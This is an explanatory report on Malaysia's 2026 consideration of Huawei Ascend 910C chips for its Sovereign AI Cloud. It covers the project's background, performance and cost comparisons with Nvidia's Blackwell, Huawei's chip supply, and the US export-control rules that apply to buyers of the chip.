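# Malaysia between US and Chinese AI technology: the Huawei chip decision of 2026

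## What is Malaysia deciding, and what is known about it?

Malaysia's government is choosing the processors for a national AI computing system, the Sovereign AI Cloud, on which it plans to spend 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). The system needs AI accelerators, processors built to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, leads that market. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, sells a competing line called Ascend. The purchase has become a matter of foreign policy because US officials warned in 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could break American export rules, and because Malaysia does a great deal of business with both American and Chinese technology companies.

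The choice became public on 7 September 2026, when Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei. Malaysia had not named a supplier at that point.

### The report of 7 September

A Bloomberg story, published in India by Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), reported that Malaysia's government was "seriously evaluating" Huawei hardware as the backbone of the project. The chip under consideration was the Ascend 910C. According to Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026), the 910C is Huawei's main product, the newer Ascend 950 line was still in limited production, and Huawei's accelerators generally trail Nvidia's.

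Malaysia was seriously evaluating the chip, but Stan wrote that nothing had been signed and that the number of chips was unclear. Wang (2026) also noted the unclear number in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. Without it, nobody outside the talks can work out the price per chip, the computing power Malaysia would get, or how much of the 2 billion ringgit would go to Huawei and how much to buildings, electricity and staff. Some coverage gives a figure of 3,000 Ascend chips, but that figure comes from a different plan, from 2025. It is also unclear whether the Malaysian state or the company that is to run the system would sign the order. This could matter a good deal, since a company with American suppliers probably has more to fear from a breach of US export rules than a ministry has.

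Outlets in Taiwan, Europe, the United States and Malaysia carried the story within three days, which makes it look better confirmed than it is. Most of these articles repeat Bloomberg's findings, and Stan, writing for The Next Web, stated that the site had not verified them. The evidence is one Bloomberg report by three journalists, based on people who were not authorised to speak publicly.

The Bloomberg report still deserves a fair amount of trust. Its sources gave details that officials could easily have denied: a chip model, a budget programme, and a trip to Washington by security officials. Malaysia's government has disowned this kind of story before. In May 2025, it took one day to distance itself from a deputy minister's announcement of an Ascend-powered AI system (Taipei Times, 2025). *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (Kannan, 2026), written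 three days after the Bloomberg story, recorded no such denial. In 2025 the trade ministry could also say that the government had no part in the project, as it did in The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025), but this time the project is the government's own.

### The sovereign AI project

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim announced the sovereign AI cloud on 2 October 2025, almost a year before the argument over its chips, at a meeting of the government's digital economy council. According to *Govt To Establish Sovereign AI Cloud To Strengthen National AI Capabilities*, a report by the national news agency Bernama, he wanted secure AI capability that could support government services, as part of a plan to make Malaysia an "AI-driven nation" by 2030. Eight days later Anwar, who is also finance minister, announced the funding in his speech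 on the 2026 budget. Bernama reported that the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates the communications industry, would develop the cloud with an investment of 2 billion ringgit.

The next day, Malaysia's Digital Ministry (2025) presented the cloud as a proposal in *Allocations In Belanjawan Madani 2026 Set To Spur Malaysia's Digital Transformation*, with the money going through MCMC. The ministry said the cloud was meant to protect national data and make large-scale AI applications possible, but it named no chip, supplier or operator. The 2 billion ringgit for the cloud is about 110 times the 18.1 million ringgit that the government set aside in the same budget for its National AI Office, which shapes AI policy. Anwar had a third aim, to support local industry, according to Sinar Daily's *MCMC to build RM2 billion 'sovereign AI cloud'*.

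"Sovereign" here means that the computers are in Malaysia, a Malaysian company runs them, and Malaysian law governs the data on them. Governments usually rent computing power from one of the large American cloud companies, which is cheaper and quicker. Anwar has objected to this several times on legal grounds, because the US Cloud Act of 2018 allows American courts to order US technology companies to hand over data they hold, even when they store it in another country. In the budget speech, he said Malaysia could no longer rely on "the old ways" now that the Act existed, according to The Star's *RM5.9bil allocated for R&D, development in the AI sector, says PM* (2025).

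Anwar returned to the subject on 2 July 2026, at a security conference in Kuala Lumpur. In Bernama's *Malaysia Needs Sovereign Cloud To Safeguard Critical Security And Personal Data* (2026), he describes the Act as giving American companies the right to take all the data from the countries where they invest. The Act is narrower than that, because it works through legal orders for particular data. But his worry is reasonable for a government with secrets to keep. He wanted a sovereign cloud only for critical security data and personal data, and he accepted that such protection has limits in an open country. In the same session he said that Malaysia remained attractive to American, Chinese and German investors.

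The September coverage describes the contents in starker terms. Kannan and *Malaysia Could Become First Country To Choose HUAWEI AI Chips*, from the Malaysian news site SAYS, both report that the system is to hold sensitive government, military and intelligence data. SAYS also quoted a more resigned Anwar on the Cloud Act. He did not think the law reasonable, "but how does one argue with President Trump?"

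The Cloud Act is a weak reason to buy Huawei chips, because it applies to companies that hold data, and a chipmaker does not hold the data that its customers process. If a Malaysian company runs the cloud on Malaysian soil, the legal position is much the same whether the accelerators come from Nvidia or Huawei. Telekom Malaysia (TM), the state-linked telecommunications company, already rents out AI computing under the label "sovereign", hosts all of it inside the country, and runs it on Nvidia chips, as TechNode Global reported when the service launched. The Act is a good argument for choosing TM over an American cloud company, but the choice of chip has to rest on other things, such as price, performance, the risk that a foreign government cuts off the supply, and the risk that someone gets at the data through the hardware.

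TM is the operator. It won a public tender to manage the project's main infrastructure, Kannan reported, without giving the date or terms. It was an obvious candidate, having launched its own cloud service, built on the open-source software OpenStack, in 2021. In slides on a government website in July 2026, TM (2026) described itself as the only local firm among the large cloud providers on a panel that the government uses. The day after the budget speech, it had praised the Sovereign AI Cloud in The Vibes' *TM applauds Govt's commitment to digital infrastructure and economic reform* (2025). TM also has a commercial interest. The brochure for its cloud service, *Cloud Alpha Edge CAE The National Platform Advancing Digital Resilience*, includes a projection that Malaysia's cloud market will reach about $15 billion by 2032.

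TM has experience with both suppliers. It uses Huawei equipment in its cloud network, but its AI computing runs on Nvidia. SAYS linked TM's selection to an existing partnership with Huawei, though TM's position is less one-sided than some coverage implies. The tender did not by itself commit Malaysia to either supplier.

The government agencies around the project have kept a similar balance between Chinese and American companies. In July 2026 the National Cyber Security Agency signed a memorandum with Huawei, in Anwar's presence, on cryptographic tools, joint research and training, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026). That month the agency signed another with the American company IBM, and this time MCMC, the body in charge of the cloud money, signed too. IBM (2026) presented that agreement as a step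 toward Malaysia's "sovereign AI". Memoranda like these are easy to sign, and neither is a contract for the cloud. They show that Huawei and an American company were both familiar partners of Malaysia's security officials two months before Bloomberg's story.

Some Malaysians doubt that local ownership of the machines is enough. Soon after the budget speech, the think tank ISIS Malaysia argued that the state should use its purchasing rules to favour local assembly, research and workers. Its *Owning the future* (2025) uses South Korea, where public contracts helped build national technologies, as its model. The think tank also wanted the cloud to train a new generation of engineers to build and maintain such systems, because the government's AI plan mostly aims to retrain existing workers to use AI. This is a demanding but useful standard for judging the chip decision. If only the vendor's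 engineers can repair the imported accelerators, Malaysia will depend on the vendor, whichever country it comes from. Anwar himself has said that Malaysia should be more than a consumer of foreign technology. Kannan's account leaves open whether Huawei has offered local assembly or training as part of this deal.

### Why the choice drew attention abroad

If Malaysia went ahead, it would be the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones, according to Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) and most other coverage. A ministry or state company somewhere may already run Ascend chips without having announced it, but it would be new for a government to do so openly, for its own sensitive data, after an American warning about that chip. Egypt is weighing a similar choice, and other governments that want cheaper computing could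 watch what happens to Malaysia before deciding.

The case is also awkward for the US government because its 2025 warning covered use of the 910C anywhere in the world, so the warning amounts to a rule about a sale between two other countries. Stan pointed out that no government had yet tested the warning by publicly refusing to follow it.

US officials have tried persuasion as well as warnings. The International Trade Administration, the part of the US Commerce Department that promotes exports, invited American companies to form groups that would sell complete AI systems abroad, and named Malaysia among the markets. Accepted groups may get help from US officials in winning contracts, priority in export licensing, and access to federal finance. Applications were to close on 30 June 2026. Any American counter-offer to Malaysia could therefore include government financing, which would matter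 against a competitor that, according to Semafor, is selling at steep discounts during a worldwide shortage of memory chips.

### The business around the contract

The contract is small beside the trade and investment that it could disturb, and following that larger story takes a few terms.

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may go to certain places or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the US controls, which cover Nvidia's advanced chips. Fortune (2025) reported that US officials asked Malaysia in 2025 to monitor every Nvidia chip that entered the country, because they suspected that some were being sent on to China. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled US items without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019.

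Malaysia's chip industry is strongest in packaging, the last stages of production, when factories cut, connect, enclose and test finished silicon. Many of its customers are foreign companies, including American and Chinese ones.

The southern state of Johor has a different business, data centres. Customers in other countries can use the chips there over a network, which is called remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import an Nvidia accelerator may still be able to rent time on one in Johor. Many figures for this boom count approved investment, which the authorities have approved but companies may not have spent yet, and in some cases never will. The figures come from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) and its investment agency, MIDA.

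### Where the decision stands

The September report drew few official responses. The prime minister's office, the Digital Ministry and Huawei did not answer Bloomberg's questions, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the story. Kannan's account contains no statement about the report from TM, MITI or the Chinese government.

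The closest thing to a Malaysian position came from one unnamed person with knowledge of the discussions in Anwar's administration, who told Bloomberg that the government regarded any decision as purely commercial. Huawei's discounts partly support this, but it is hard to accept as a full description. Anwar has justified the project from the start by the need to protect security data, and the officials who were preparing to discuss it with the Americans came from the National Security Council, which his office heads. Calling the decision commercial is also convenient for the government, because it would let Malaysia buy from Huawei without appearing to take China's side.

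US officials argued that "untrusted suppliers" endanger national security when they handle sensitive intelligence. According to SAYS, they raised their security concerns after TM became the project's main operator. Kannan said that, in response, officials of Malaysia's National Security Council would travel to Washington later in September for talks, and that the government was considering another tender in which Nvidia and its American competitor AMD could bid.

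The second tender would let Malaysia answer the American complaint without turning Huawei down, and it would force both sides to improve their offers. A buyer can get a better price from one supplier by appearing to lean toward the other. Nothing in the reporting shows that anyone spoke to Bloomberg for that reason. But Malaysia could appear to be "leaning toward Huawei" whether it had nearly decided or was still bargaining, and the September evidence doesn't establish which.

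The next occasion for news was the 2027 budget, which Anwar presented on 9 October 2026 at a record 510 billion ringgit, up from 470 billion the year before (The Star, *Budget 2027*, 2026). The Digital Ministry's priorities under it were a stronger digital ecosystem, local technical talent and a workforce ready for the "AI Nation" of 2030 (The Star, *Digital Ministry pushes AI nation goal under Budget 2027*, 2026). *Belanjawan 2027 komitmen kerajaan perluas infrastruktur digital* (Wanpa, 2026) described a continuing commitment to digital infrastructure and connectivity. These general aims fit a cloud built on either company's chips.

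The latest dated account of the choice is still Kannan's, from 10 September 2026, which was almost three months old by early December. In September, Malaysia had not chosen a chip supplier. TM had the job of running the system, and the Ascend 910C was under serious evaluation. The Washington talks were still to come, and a second tender was possible.

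## Can Huawei's chips do the work?

Huawei's chips can handle most of what a government cloud is likely to run. The Ascend 910C is much slower than Nvidia's current chips and uses more electricity for the same computing, but a large enough group of them can run today's AI models for many people at once. Whether Malaysia should buy them is harder to answer, and depends mostly on the price and on whether Huawei has chips to spare.

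### One chip against another

Huawei's chips are most fairly compared with an Nvidia chip that Malaysia could plausibly order in late 2026 if the US government allowed the sale. The best candidate is Blackwell, which Nvidia sells in a 72-chip rack called the GB200 NVL72. Nvidia planned to start shipping a faster generation, Rubin, in the second half of 2026, so using Blackwell slightly favors Huawei.

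Huawei's Ascend 910C chip consists of two identical processors, called dies, which sit in one package and share eight stacks of fast memory. Huawei's engineers describe the design in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* likens the chip to two of the earlier 910B chips put together. Huawei cannot get the most advanced manufacturing, so it uses more silicon. It sells the 910C in a system of up to 384 chips, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which its cloud business calls CloudMatrix 384.

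The table compares single chips, then whole systems. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, measured here with the 16-bit numbers common in training.

| | One 910C | One Blackwell | 384 × 910C | 72 × Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (petaflops) | 0.78 | 2.5 | 300 | 180 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 49 | 14 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 3.2 | 8 | 1,230 | 576 |
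| Power (kilowatts) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 560 | 145 |

The first three rows come from Nvidia's specifications and *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The power figures, which include the network and other equipment, are estimates based on the ratios in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

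A single 910C has about a third of Blackwell's arithmetic speed, two-thirds of its memory capacity and 40% of its memory speed. Its links to other chips are much slower than Blackwell's. China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (2026), a translation of a Huawei Cloud analysis, gives 196 gigabytes a second per processor. Huawei's paper counts links die by die, so the whole chip may have twice that, but Nvidia specifies 900 in each direction for Blackwell. The 910C's closest Nvidia match is the older H200, with about 0.99 petaflops and 141 gigabytes of memory.

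Blackwell can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but much faster, and many models now run acceptably with them. The shortest format on the 910C is 8-bit, so the performance gap between the chips is wider for those models.

The 910C's specification is in some doubt. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that Huawei probably meant the chip to double the 910B's performance but cut the specification back to the 910B's level, possibly because of manufacturing trouble. Huawei's paper describes a full two-die chip. That account is probably right for Huawei's own cloud, since its engineers had direct access to the machine, but chips from other batches may be weaker. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found that the newer Ascend 950 comes in many variants because only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target. Huawei sells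 the rest as lower grades, pairing weaker memory with weaker processors, and it sold the 910B in several grades too. Malaysia would therefore want the exact grade written into any contract.

### How 384 weaker chips outrun 72 stronger ones

Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, each about a third as fast, so its total computing speed is about 1.7 times as high. The hard part is making the chips work as one machine. Engineers split a large model across many chips, which must repeatedly exchange partial results while they produce an answer, and slow links between the chips leave them idle.

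Huawei's background in telecommunications helps it connect the chips. Two layers of switches link every chip in the system to every other, with optical cables between the racks. By Huawei's own measurements, bandwidth falls by less than 3% when data travels to another server, and the delay grows by less than a millionth of a second. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei's chips were a generation behind, but that its way of connecting them was arguably a generation ahead of what Nvidia sold in April 2025.

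The Huawei system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches, while Nvidia's fills one. It contains 6,912 optical modules. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with a similar design in 2022 but dropped it because the optics made it too expensive and unreliable and used too much power. Huawei's system draws about four times as much power as Nvidia's but does only 1.7 times as much arithmetic, so it uses 2.3 to 2.5 times as much electricity per unit of computing.

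That is a good trade in China, which has plenty of power and too few advanced chips. Tom's Hardware put the price of electricity in some Chinese regions at $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025. Malaysia, however, can ask for Nvidia chips, so it has a reason to accept the higher power use only if it gets something in return, such as a much lower price or a supplier outside American control.

### What a government cloud has to run

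The Malaysian government has described the cloud's purpose only in general terms, so its workload can only be inferred. Government offices mostly want AI to search and summarise documents, translate, answer questions from the public and help staff write. Malaysia could do all of this with open models, which anyone can download. It might also fine-tune some of them (train them a little further) on, for example, Malay text or a ministry's files.

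Running a finished model for users, called serving, has two stages. The system first reads the user's text, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Then it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chips have to fetch the model's numbers from memory again for each token they write, so memory speed often limits the speed of writing. In figures from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, each H800, an older Nvidia chip, read 4,026 new tokens a second and wrote 1,850. The 910C is closer to Blackwell in memory speed than in arithmetic, so it is less far behind at writing than its arithmetic speed suggests.

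How many chips a model needs depends on how much memory each chip has. DeepSeek's R1 model of 2025 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At 8 bits each, they take up about 671 gigabytes. Huawei puts eight 910Cs in one server, with about 1,000 gigabytes of memory in total, so a single server can hold the model and leave room for users' conversations.

Huawei's chips can also handle fine-tuning. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take roughly 2 × 10²⁰ calculations. A 384-chip system running at 30% of its peak speed could do that in about 40 minutes. The same system would need about 35 years to train a frontier model from scratch, if that takes 10²⁶ calculations. Weak chips are the biggest handicap in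 frontier training, but nothing in the plans for the Sovereign AI Cloud suggests that Malaysia wants to attempt it.

### CUDA and CANN

Most AI developers use a framework such as PyTorch instead of writing instructions for a chip directly. The framework turns a model into standard operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and a lower layer of software carries out those operations on the hardware. Nvidia's layer, CUDA, dates from 2007, and developers write most AI code assuming that it is available. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, short for "compute architecture for neural networks". It has the same main parts as CUDA: a driver to control the chip, a runtime to manage memory and schedule work, and libraries of ready-made operations.

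Moving a model from CUDA to CANN is easy if the model uses only standard operations, because Huawei's adapter for PyTorch passes them to CANN and the code needs few changes. But developers often write their own CUDA routines to make a model faster, and moving those is harder. Someone has to rewrite them for Ascend, check that the results still match, and tune them again for speed. Huawei's paper calls porting "almost friction-free", but Huawei is selling the chips.

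On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its basic software tools that run on Huawei's Ascend chips. One of them lets developers use the same Python interface on Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to *华为徐直军称按华为数据昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，但供货仍远不能满足国内需求* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu. The project notes thank Huawei for technical help. Huxiu added that switching a whole model is still not automatic, because customers have to tune for speed and test for stability.

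Shan and Patel are more positive, and call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed". They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, perhaps by 2027. This is good news for Malaysia, because other teams can reuse some of the hardest engineering, which is now public. But software that DeepSeek tuned for the Ascend 950 may not run as well on the 910C, and TM's engineers, who are used to Nvidia chips for AI, would have to learn a new system. If the cloud offers a handful of popular open models, the extra work is probably manageable and would come mostly at the start. It would be much greater if every ministry and university brought its own code.

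### Does Huawei have chips to sell?

Huawei has made a lot of 910C chips. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it had obtained enough dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, for about 1.05 million of them across 2024 and 2025, and had stockpiled enough memory for 1.6 million. In September 2026 Huawei said it had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with the 910C, which would contain about 384,000 chips if all were full size.

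Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's leaders, said that supply fell far short of demand from Chinese customers, Huxiu reported in October. Yu Chengdong, another senior executive, said that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up. The factories still use an older generation of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, because Chinese machines for the newer generation are in development.

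Demand within China is limiting Huawei's exports. On 21 September, two weeks after the Bloomberg story about Malaysia, Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei had put its worldwide launch on hold. This makes a Malaysian order less likely, but doesn't rule one out. Ten thousand chips would fill about 26 SuperPoDs, less than 3% of what Huawei has deployed, and Huawei might well supply them to the first foreign government to choose Ascend openly.

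The shortage also makes Huawei's reported discounts harder to understand, because prices in China were rising. Huxiu, citing Reuters, reported quotes of more than 250,000 yuan (roughly $35,000) per card for the 950DT, a version of the Ascend 950, up 20% to 50% in two months. The cheaper 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, partly because memory was expensive. Huawei may be willing to lose money on a prestigious foreign customer, or it may have 910Cs to spare as Chinese buyers move to newer chips. Either would explain a discount, but Malaysia might not get the same price on a second order.

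In October, Huawei's 950PR, mainly for serving models, was on sale only in small volumes. Huawei was still testing large systems built on the 950DT, which it aims mainly at training, and expected volume supply around the end of the year. Huawei's published specifications for a cabinet of 64 950DTs work out at 0.49 petaflops per chip in 16-bit arithmetic, well below the older 910C. The 950DT makes up for this with faster memory and with 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which suit serving. Huawei plans to launch the next generation, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), so a Malaysian cloud that opened after that with 910Cs would start two generations behind.

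The best evidence from live use came on 1 December, when DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said the system already handled large-scale user traffic. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), inputs averaged about 98,000 tokens, the length of a book. The typical user waited 0.28 seconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second, which is fast enough for government services.

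DeepSeek reported that each card read 929,600 tokens a second at full load, but 97.2% of those tokens were repeats whose results the system had already stored, so the rate for new text was about 26,000 a second. DeepSeek also estimated that each card earned about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a 250,000-yuan card would earn back its price in about three months of constant work, before the cost of power, servers and staff.

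These are DeepSeek's own numbers, for its own model, on the 950DT. They show that Ascend chips can carry heavy traffic when an expert team tunes the software. Malaysia is evaluating an older chip, and TM does not have DeepSeek's engineers.

### What 2 billion ringgit would buy

Since the number of chips is unknown, only a rough estimate is possible. This one makes four assumptions:

- 60% of the budget, 1.2 billion ringgit or about $296 million, goes on AI systems. The rest pays for buildings, power supply, storage, software and staff.
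- A 910C costs $25,000, including its share of the server and network. The quotes for the 950PR and 950DT cards, roughly $11,000 and $35,000, suggest that this is reasonable, but Malaysia's price could be well above or below it.
- A Blackwell chip costs $50,000 on the same basis.
- Speed and power per chip are those in the first table. Cooling would add to the power.

| Assumed price per chip | Chips | Arithmetic (petaflops) | Power (megawatts) |
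|---|---|---|---|
| 910C at $15,000 | 19,800 | 15,400 | 29 |
| **910C at $25,000** | 11,900 | 9,300 | 17 |
| 910C at $35,000 | 8,500 | 6,600 | 12 |
| Blackwell at $40,000 | 7,400 | 18,500 | 15 |
| **Blackwell at $50,000** | 5,900 | 14,800 | 12 |
| Blackwell at $60,000 | 4,900 | 12,400 | 10 |

At the middle prices, Nvidia's chips give Malaysia 1.6 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's and use about 30% less power. The gap is smaller for serving models, because the Nvidia chips have only 1.25 times the total memory speed and the Huawei chips have about a third more total memory. Changing the share spent on chips would scale every row equally and leave the comparison unchanged.

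If a Blackwell chip costs $50,000, a 910C has to cost about $15,600 to give the same arithmetic for the money, or $20,000 to give the same memory speed. Electricity lowers both figures, because Malaysia needs two and a half to three times as many 910Cs to do the same work. At 0.50 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, five years of constant running costs about $7,900 for each 910C and $10,900 for each Blackwell chip. With electricity included, the 910C breaks even at about $11,000 on arithmetic and $16,500 on memory speed. Even for serving, the job that suits the 910C best, Huawei would have to sell it for about a third of Nvidia's price to make it the cheaper choice.

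## What do US and Chinese law say about buying Huawei's AI chips?

The US government treats almost any dealing in Huawei's Ascend 910C, in any country, as a probable breach of American export rules. China's government has responded that anyone who helps enforce that position may be breaking Chinese law. In principle, a Malaysian buyer could therefore get into trouble with the US for taking Huawei's chips and with China for refusing them. The American risk is much larger in practice. It includes fines, but the greater danger is that the US government could withhold American technology that Telekom Malaysia (TM), the project's operator, relies on.

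### How US rules reach a Chinese chip in Malaysia

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the American position on 13 May 2025 in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*. It warned that using three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, could break US export controls. Since none of these is an American product, BIS first had to explain why American rules cover them.

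BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls from American goods to certain goods that other countries make with American technology. A chip can fall under the rule because its designers used American software, or because the factory used machines that are themselves products of American software or technology. BIS thinks one or both are likely for every advanced Chinese AI chip. That assumption is reasonable because American companies dominate chip-design software and make many of the machines in advanced factories, including Chinese ones.

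The rule applies only to powerful chips. US regulators score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The main threshold for AI chips is 4,800. The 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so it scores about 12,500, and even one of its two dies would exceed the threshold. Choosing a newer Huawei chip wouldn't avoid the rule, because BIS called its list of chips illustrative and the Ascend 950DT scores about 7,800 on Huawei's published figures.

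According to BIS, a chip covered by US rules needs American licences for the transfer of design files to the factory, the return of finished chips to the designer, and any part that certain Entity List companies, such as Huawei, play in the deal. BIS wrote of a "high probability" that the chips needed licences and concluded that without them the design or production likely broke the rules, though it did not claim to have traced a particular batch. Huawei's apparent use of dies from TSMC supports that conclusion, because TSMC relies on American equipment and would have needed a licence to make them for Huawei.

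General Prohibition 10, an older part of the US export regulations, extends the legal risk to Huawei's customers. It forbids anyone to deal in an item they know is involved in a violation. Among other things, a buyer may not "finance, order, buy, remove, conceal, store, use" the item or have it serviced. Lichtenbaum (2025) points out in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that being aware of a high probability of a violation counts as knowledge. Lichtenbaum, now a lawyer in private practice, once oversaw export controls as an assistant secretary of commerce.

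The prohibition applies only to buyers who are aware of a violation, and BIS gave every buyer that awareness by announcing that Ascend chips probably involve one. A Malaysian company could be liable even if it bought the chips from a Chinese company, paid in yuan and never spoke to an American, because US authority over a chip continues through each sale.

To comply with US export rules, a buyer can ask the supplier to confirm that BIS authorised the transfer of both the design and the chips, though Huawei probably has no such papers. The buyer can also ask BIS for permission, which Malaysian officials could have raised in their planned Washington talks. Approval seems unlikely, because BIS issued the guidance to discourage this kind of purchase.

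BIS also promised not to act against anyone who obtains a chip solely to find out what it can do. Malaysian engineers could therefore test a 910C in a laboratory, but a trial service for ministries would go well beyond that. Negotiating a purchase may be riskier. Lichtenbaum notes that a related regulation also prohibits negotiations to facilitate a forbidden deal. On a literal reading, talks with Huawei about price and delivery could already be a breach.

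### From "anywhere in the world" to "the risks"

The Commerce Department's first press release was blunter than the guidance, stating that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Days later the department changed the text, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported. The revised version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May but refers only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips.

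The first wording made every use a violation, while the second allows a buyer to show that the chips had the right licences. The difference is small for someone deciding whether to order a 910C, because the guidance still includes the presumption against the chip and the threat of prison. The law firm Freshfields concluded that the guidance effectively requires a licence for any use of the chips.

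China had complained that the announcement went against what the two countries had just agreed at trade talks in Geneva. Its Commerce Ministry noted the softer press release but said the guidance itself was unchanged. The ministry was largely right about the legal effect, so the edit helped relations between the two governments more than it helped a buyer in Malaysia.

### Is the guidance binding?

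General Prohibition 10 is a binding regulation. The guidance explains how BIS intends to apply it but is not itself a law or regulation. If a buyer fought the case, BIS would have to prove that the chips were involved in a violation and that the buyer knew it, and a judge could reject the presumption.

According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, BIS had never before issued a presumption of this kind. Lichtenbaum traces the method to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 BIS began publishing lists of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of US controls, and it eventually named hundreds. A company that serviced a listed plane could then no longer claim that it hadn't known about the apparent violation.

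BIS had stronger evidence for its aircraft lists, because it could identify individual planes and the flights they had made. With Ascend chips, it presumes a violation for a whole class of products. The presumption is probably correct for most 910Cs, but BIS would have a harder time proving it for one shipment to Malaysia, since the records are in China.

BIS officials have also told industry groups that they read the prohibition broadly. According to Lichtenbaum, they would apply it to a company that supplies any part for a server containing an Ascend chip, and would count a software update that supports the chip as servicing it. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, because a company that sells an ordinary part is arguably not dealing in the Ascend chip. He wanted BIS to publish its interpretation and its reasoning.

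The guidance lists imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges as possible penalties, but gives no amounts. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. A civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. If Malaysia spent $296 million on Huawei systems, as assumed in the earlier price comparison, the maximum civil penalty would be about $590 million, more than the project's whole budget. BIS would be unlikely to seek anything close to that from a friendly country. Losing export privileges is the more serious threat for a technology company, which could no longer obtain goods and software that US rules cover.

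No public case shows BIS punishing a foreign buyer of Ascend chips. Lichtenbaum cited none in August 2025, and in September 2026 Stan still described the guidance as untested by any government. This gives Malaysia little assurance, because Huawei has sold few of these chips abroad and BIS has therefore had few buyers to pursue. A large public order by a government would also be harder for BIS to ignore than a small private one.

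The guidance appears to have still been in force in early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists it as adopted in May 2025. The US chip rule of November 2026 formally repealed most of an older set of controls but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Huawei guidance therefore still has its legal basis.

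### The announcement that Malaysia withdrew

The guidance became a problem for Malaysia within a week. On 19 May 2025, Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, launched the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure project. She said Malaysia would be the first country to activate "Ascend GPU-powered AI servers at national scale", according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025). Her prepared remarks promised 3,000 units of "Huawei's primary AI offering" by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). DeepSeek would supply an AI model.

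The AI cloud in place at the launch was much smaller. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack* reported that a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, ran the first AI cloud, and that Teo had said it used eight Ascend chips. The larger number came from a plan by Skyvast and a Chinese technology firm, Leadyo.

It is unclear whether the 3,000 units were servers, as some reports say, or individual chips (GPUs), as Developing Telecoms says. If each server held eight chips, 3,000 servers would hold 24,000 chips and cost about $600 million at the $25,000 per chip assumed earlier. Three thousand single chips would cost about $75 million, which is more believable for a company that was starting with eight.

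The next day, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, shared reports of the speech and used them to defend the repeal of the AI diffusion rule (Fortune, 2025). The Biden administration had written the rule to limit how many American AI chips much of the world could buy, and the Commerce Department had announced its repeal in the same press release as the Huawei guidance. Sacks suggested that the repeal had come "just in time" (Malay Mail, 2025). He argued that countries unable to buy American chips would turn to Huawei.

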